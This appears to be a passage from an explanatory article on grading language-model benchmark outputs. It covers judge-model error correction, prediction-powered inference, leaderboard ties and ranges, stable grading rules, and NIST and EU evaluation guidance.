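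Using a judge model isn't always worth this effort. If people marked 200 randomly chosen responses without the judge, the margin would be 6.9 points, so the judge is worth using here. But when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, none was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels used alone. If f and g are equal, the correction can be more precise than human marking only if both are below about 15%.

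Correction works worst for poor graders because it divides by 1 − f − g, which is small when the grader makes many errors. Fiedler warns that a small factor makes the result unstable. For Gemma in Fiedler's biology experiment, the factor was about 0.15 at most, so the correction would multiply any chance error in the score more than sixfold.

### Estimating the rates for each model

Correcting every model's score with the same pair of error rates can't fix a ranking, because it applies the same linear formula to every score and leaves their order unchanged. It may also make some scores less accurate.

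The stronger model in the previous section had a true accuracy of 64% but scored 57.6%. With its own rates (f = 0.10 and g = 0), the corrected score is 0.576/0.90, or 64%. With the weaker model's rates, it is (0.576 − 0.12)/0.86, or 53%, which is further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected score. The weaker model would still rank first, at 56%.

A grader's error rates can also change as models improve or questions become harder. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a grader without an answer key accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger one's. The grader rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Error rates measured on an older model or an easier test may therefore be badly wrong for a new one.

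Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a judge's marks with human labels. It starts from the judge's score on all responses and adds the difference between the human score and the judge's score on a labelled sample. If the judge accepts 60.2% of all responses, and people accept 57.5% of a random sample of which the judge accepts 62%, the estimate is 60.2 + 57.5 − 62, or 55.7%. A newer version, which Fiedler also tests, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ to reduce the variance:

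a = h + λ(s − s′)

Here h and s′ are the human score and the judge's score on the sample. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method.

This method never divides by 1 − f − g, but it requires a labelled sample that resembles the responses being scored. Suppose f is 0.10, g is 0.30, and the model's true accuracy is 50%, so the judge accepts 60% of its responses. Suppose also that the labelled sample comes from easier questions, and the model gets 75% of them right. The judge accepts 75% of that sample too, so the basic method finds no error to correct and leaves the estimate at 60%. The formula with f and g gives the correct 50%, provided the two rates are the same on both sets. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives that formula, and its result for the margin of error assumes that the labelled and graded samples are independent.

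### One score, a range or a tie

The simplest way to report a result is to give one score and state the grading rule used. A reader can then reproduce the score but can't tell whether another reasonable rule would have changed it.

A range across rules gives that information, but it depends on which rules the evaluator includes. One bad pattern can widen a model's range to 70 points, as the flexible rule did for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The evaluator should therefore include only rules that did well in the human check. Ranges can also hide a clear ranking of the models, as these results from Parupudi show.

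| Model | Reference score | Range over 26 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 80.0% | 28.4–81.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9% | 55.9–80.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 62.9% | 47.6–66.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 54.7% | 39.5–60.8% |

The ranges overlap within both the upper and the lower pair of models. But Gemma4-12B and Qwen3-14B change places under 21 configurations, while Mixtral leads Llama3.2-3B under all 26. Because a range describes each model separately, an evaluator has to compare the models under each rule to know whether their order is reliable.

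A leaderboard can show these comparisons by tying models whose order is uncertain. Two models would tie if switching from one validated grading rule to another reversed their order, or if the gap between them was within the margin of error. Parupudi's stricter test, which uses only the stable questions, would also tie Mixtral with Llama3.2-3B.

Ties don't always divide models into separate groups. Model A may be tied with B, and B with C, while A is clearly ahead of C. A leaderboard can then show a range of ranks for each model: 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C.

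Tied ranks suit a reader who is choosing between models, but a company comparing one model with a safety cutoff needs the corrected score and its margin of error instead.

### Keeping one rule for years

Leaderboard operators can object that a fixed rule, even an imperfect one, makes this year's results comparable with last year's. The International Network partly agrees. It recommends in its guide that evaluators should always grade outputs with the same criteria and graders, though they may adapt prompts to each model to find out what it can do.

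A fixed rule that suits one model family better than another will distort the ranking for as long as it stays in place. Suppose a rule reads only boxed answers and therefore misses 15% of one family's right answers but 2% of another's. In the first section, these error rates put a model with a true accuracy of 72% ahead of one with 80%.

The rule may not even make results comparable over time. If the first family's next model has learned to box its answers but is no better at mathematics, f falls from 15% to 2%. With a true accuracy of 70% for both models, the score rises from 59.5% to 68.6%, so the leaderboard shows a gain of about nine points that comes entirely from formatting.

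If the operator of a test saves the models' responses, it can give each grading rule a version number, regrade the old responses when the rule changes, and publish the scores under both versions for a while. Regrading works even for models that are no longer available.

An operator who relies on a commercial judge may have to change the grader anyway, because the provider can withdraw it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes this as a significant operational problem in a test of whether language models steer home buyers by race. The Alliance, a US civil rights group, asks evaluators to plan ahead for replacing a judge. Its staff also had to read the raw data to find invented content and broken prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

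### What official guidance asks for

On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft of voluntary guidance. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST invited comments until 31 March in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network's guide still linked to this draft.

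According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft covers scoring settings, sensitivity to prompts, common bugs and statistical uncertainty. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and calls for suitably qualified claims. Transcripts would let outsiders regrade the responses.

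The comment mentions no specific practice for extraction rules or validating judges, though the draft may contain one. The Princeton researchers do ask NIST to warn about grading errors. In a customer-service benchmark, an agent that correctly solved a task with high confidence could look overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only verified tasks, nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved.

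NIST AI 800-3 uses a statistical model to estimate uncertainty in benchmark results. NIST illustrates the method with 22 leading models on three benchmarks and reports that it is often more precise than current techniques.

The International Network's guide is more explicit about grading. It recommends validating all automatic scoring, including extraction rules and judge models, against human judgements on a representative sample. For judge models, it suggests using several models or rubrics, measuring how well they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference. It also recommends reading transcripts for formatting errors, but it doesn't explain how to compare extraction rules or how many labels to collect.

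The guide doesn't fully cover tests of AI agents, and it excludes studies of how much a model helps people, although companies use both for safety thresholds. NIST asked for comments on a separate draft about such studies on 24 November 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the US administration's current term for AI.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets broader requirements. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result holds for the test as the company ran it, and external validity means that it also holds in real conditions. These terms don't refer specifically to extraction rules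 or judges, but a company could hardly demonstrate internal validity if its grader rejected a third of a model's correct answers. Nobody could reproduce a score without knowing the grading rule.
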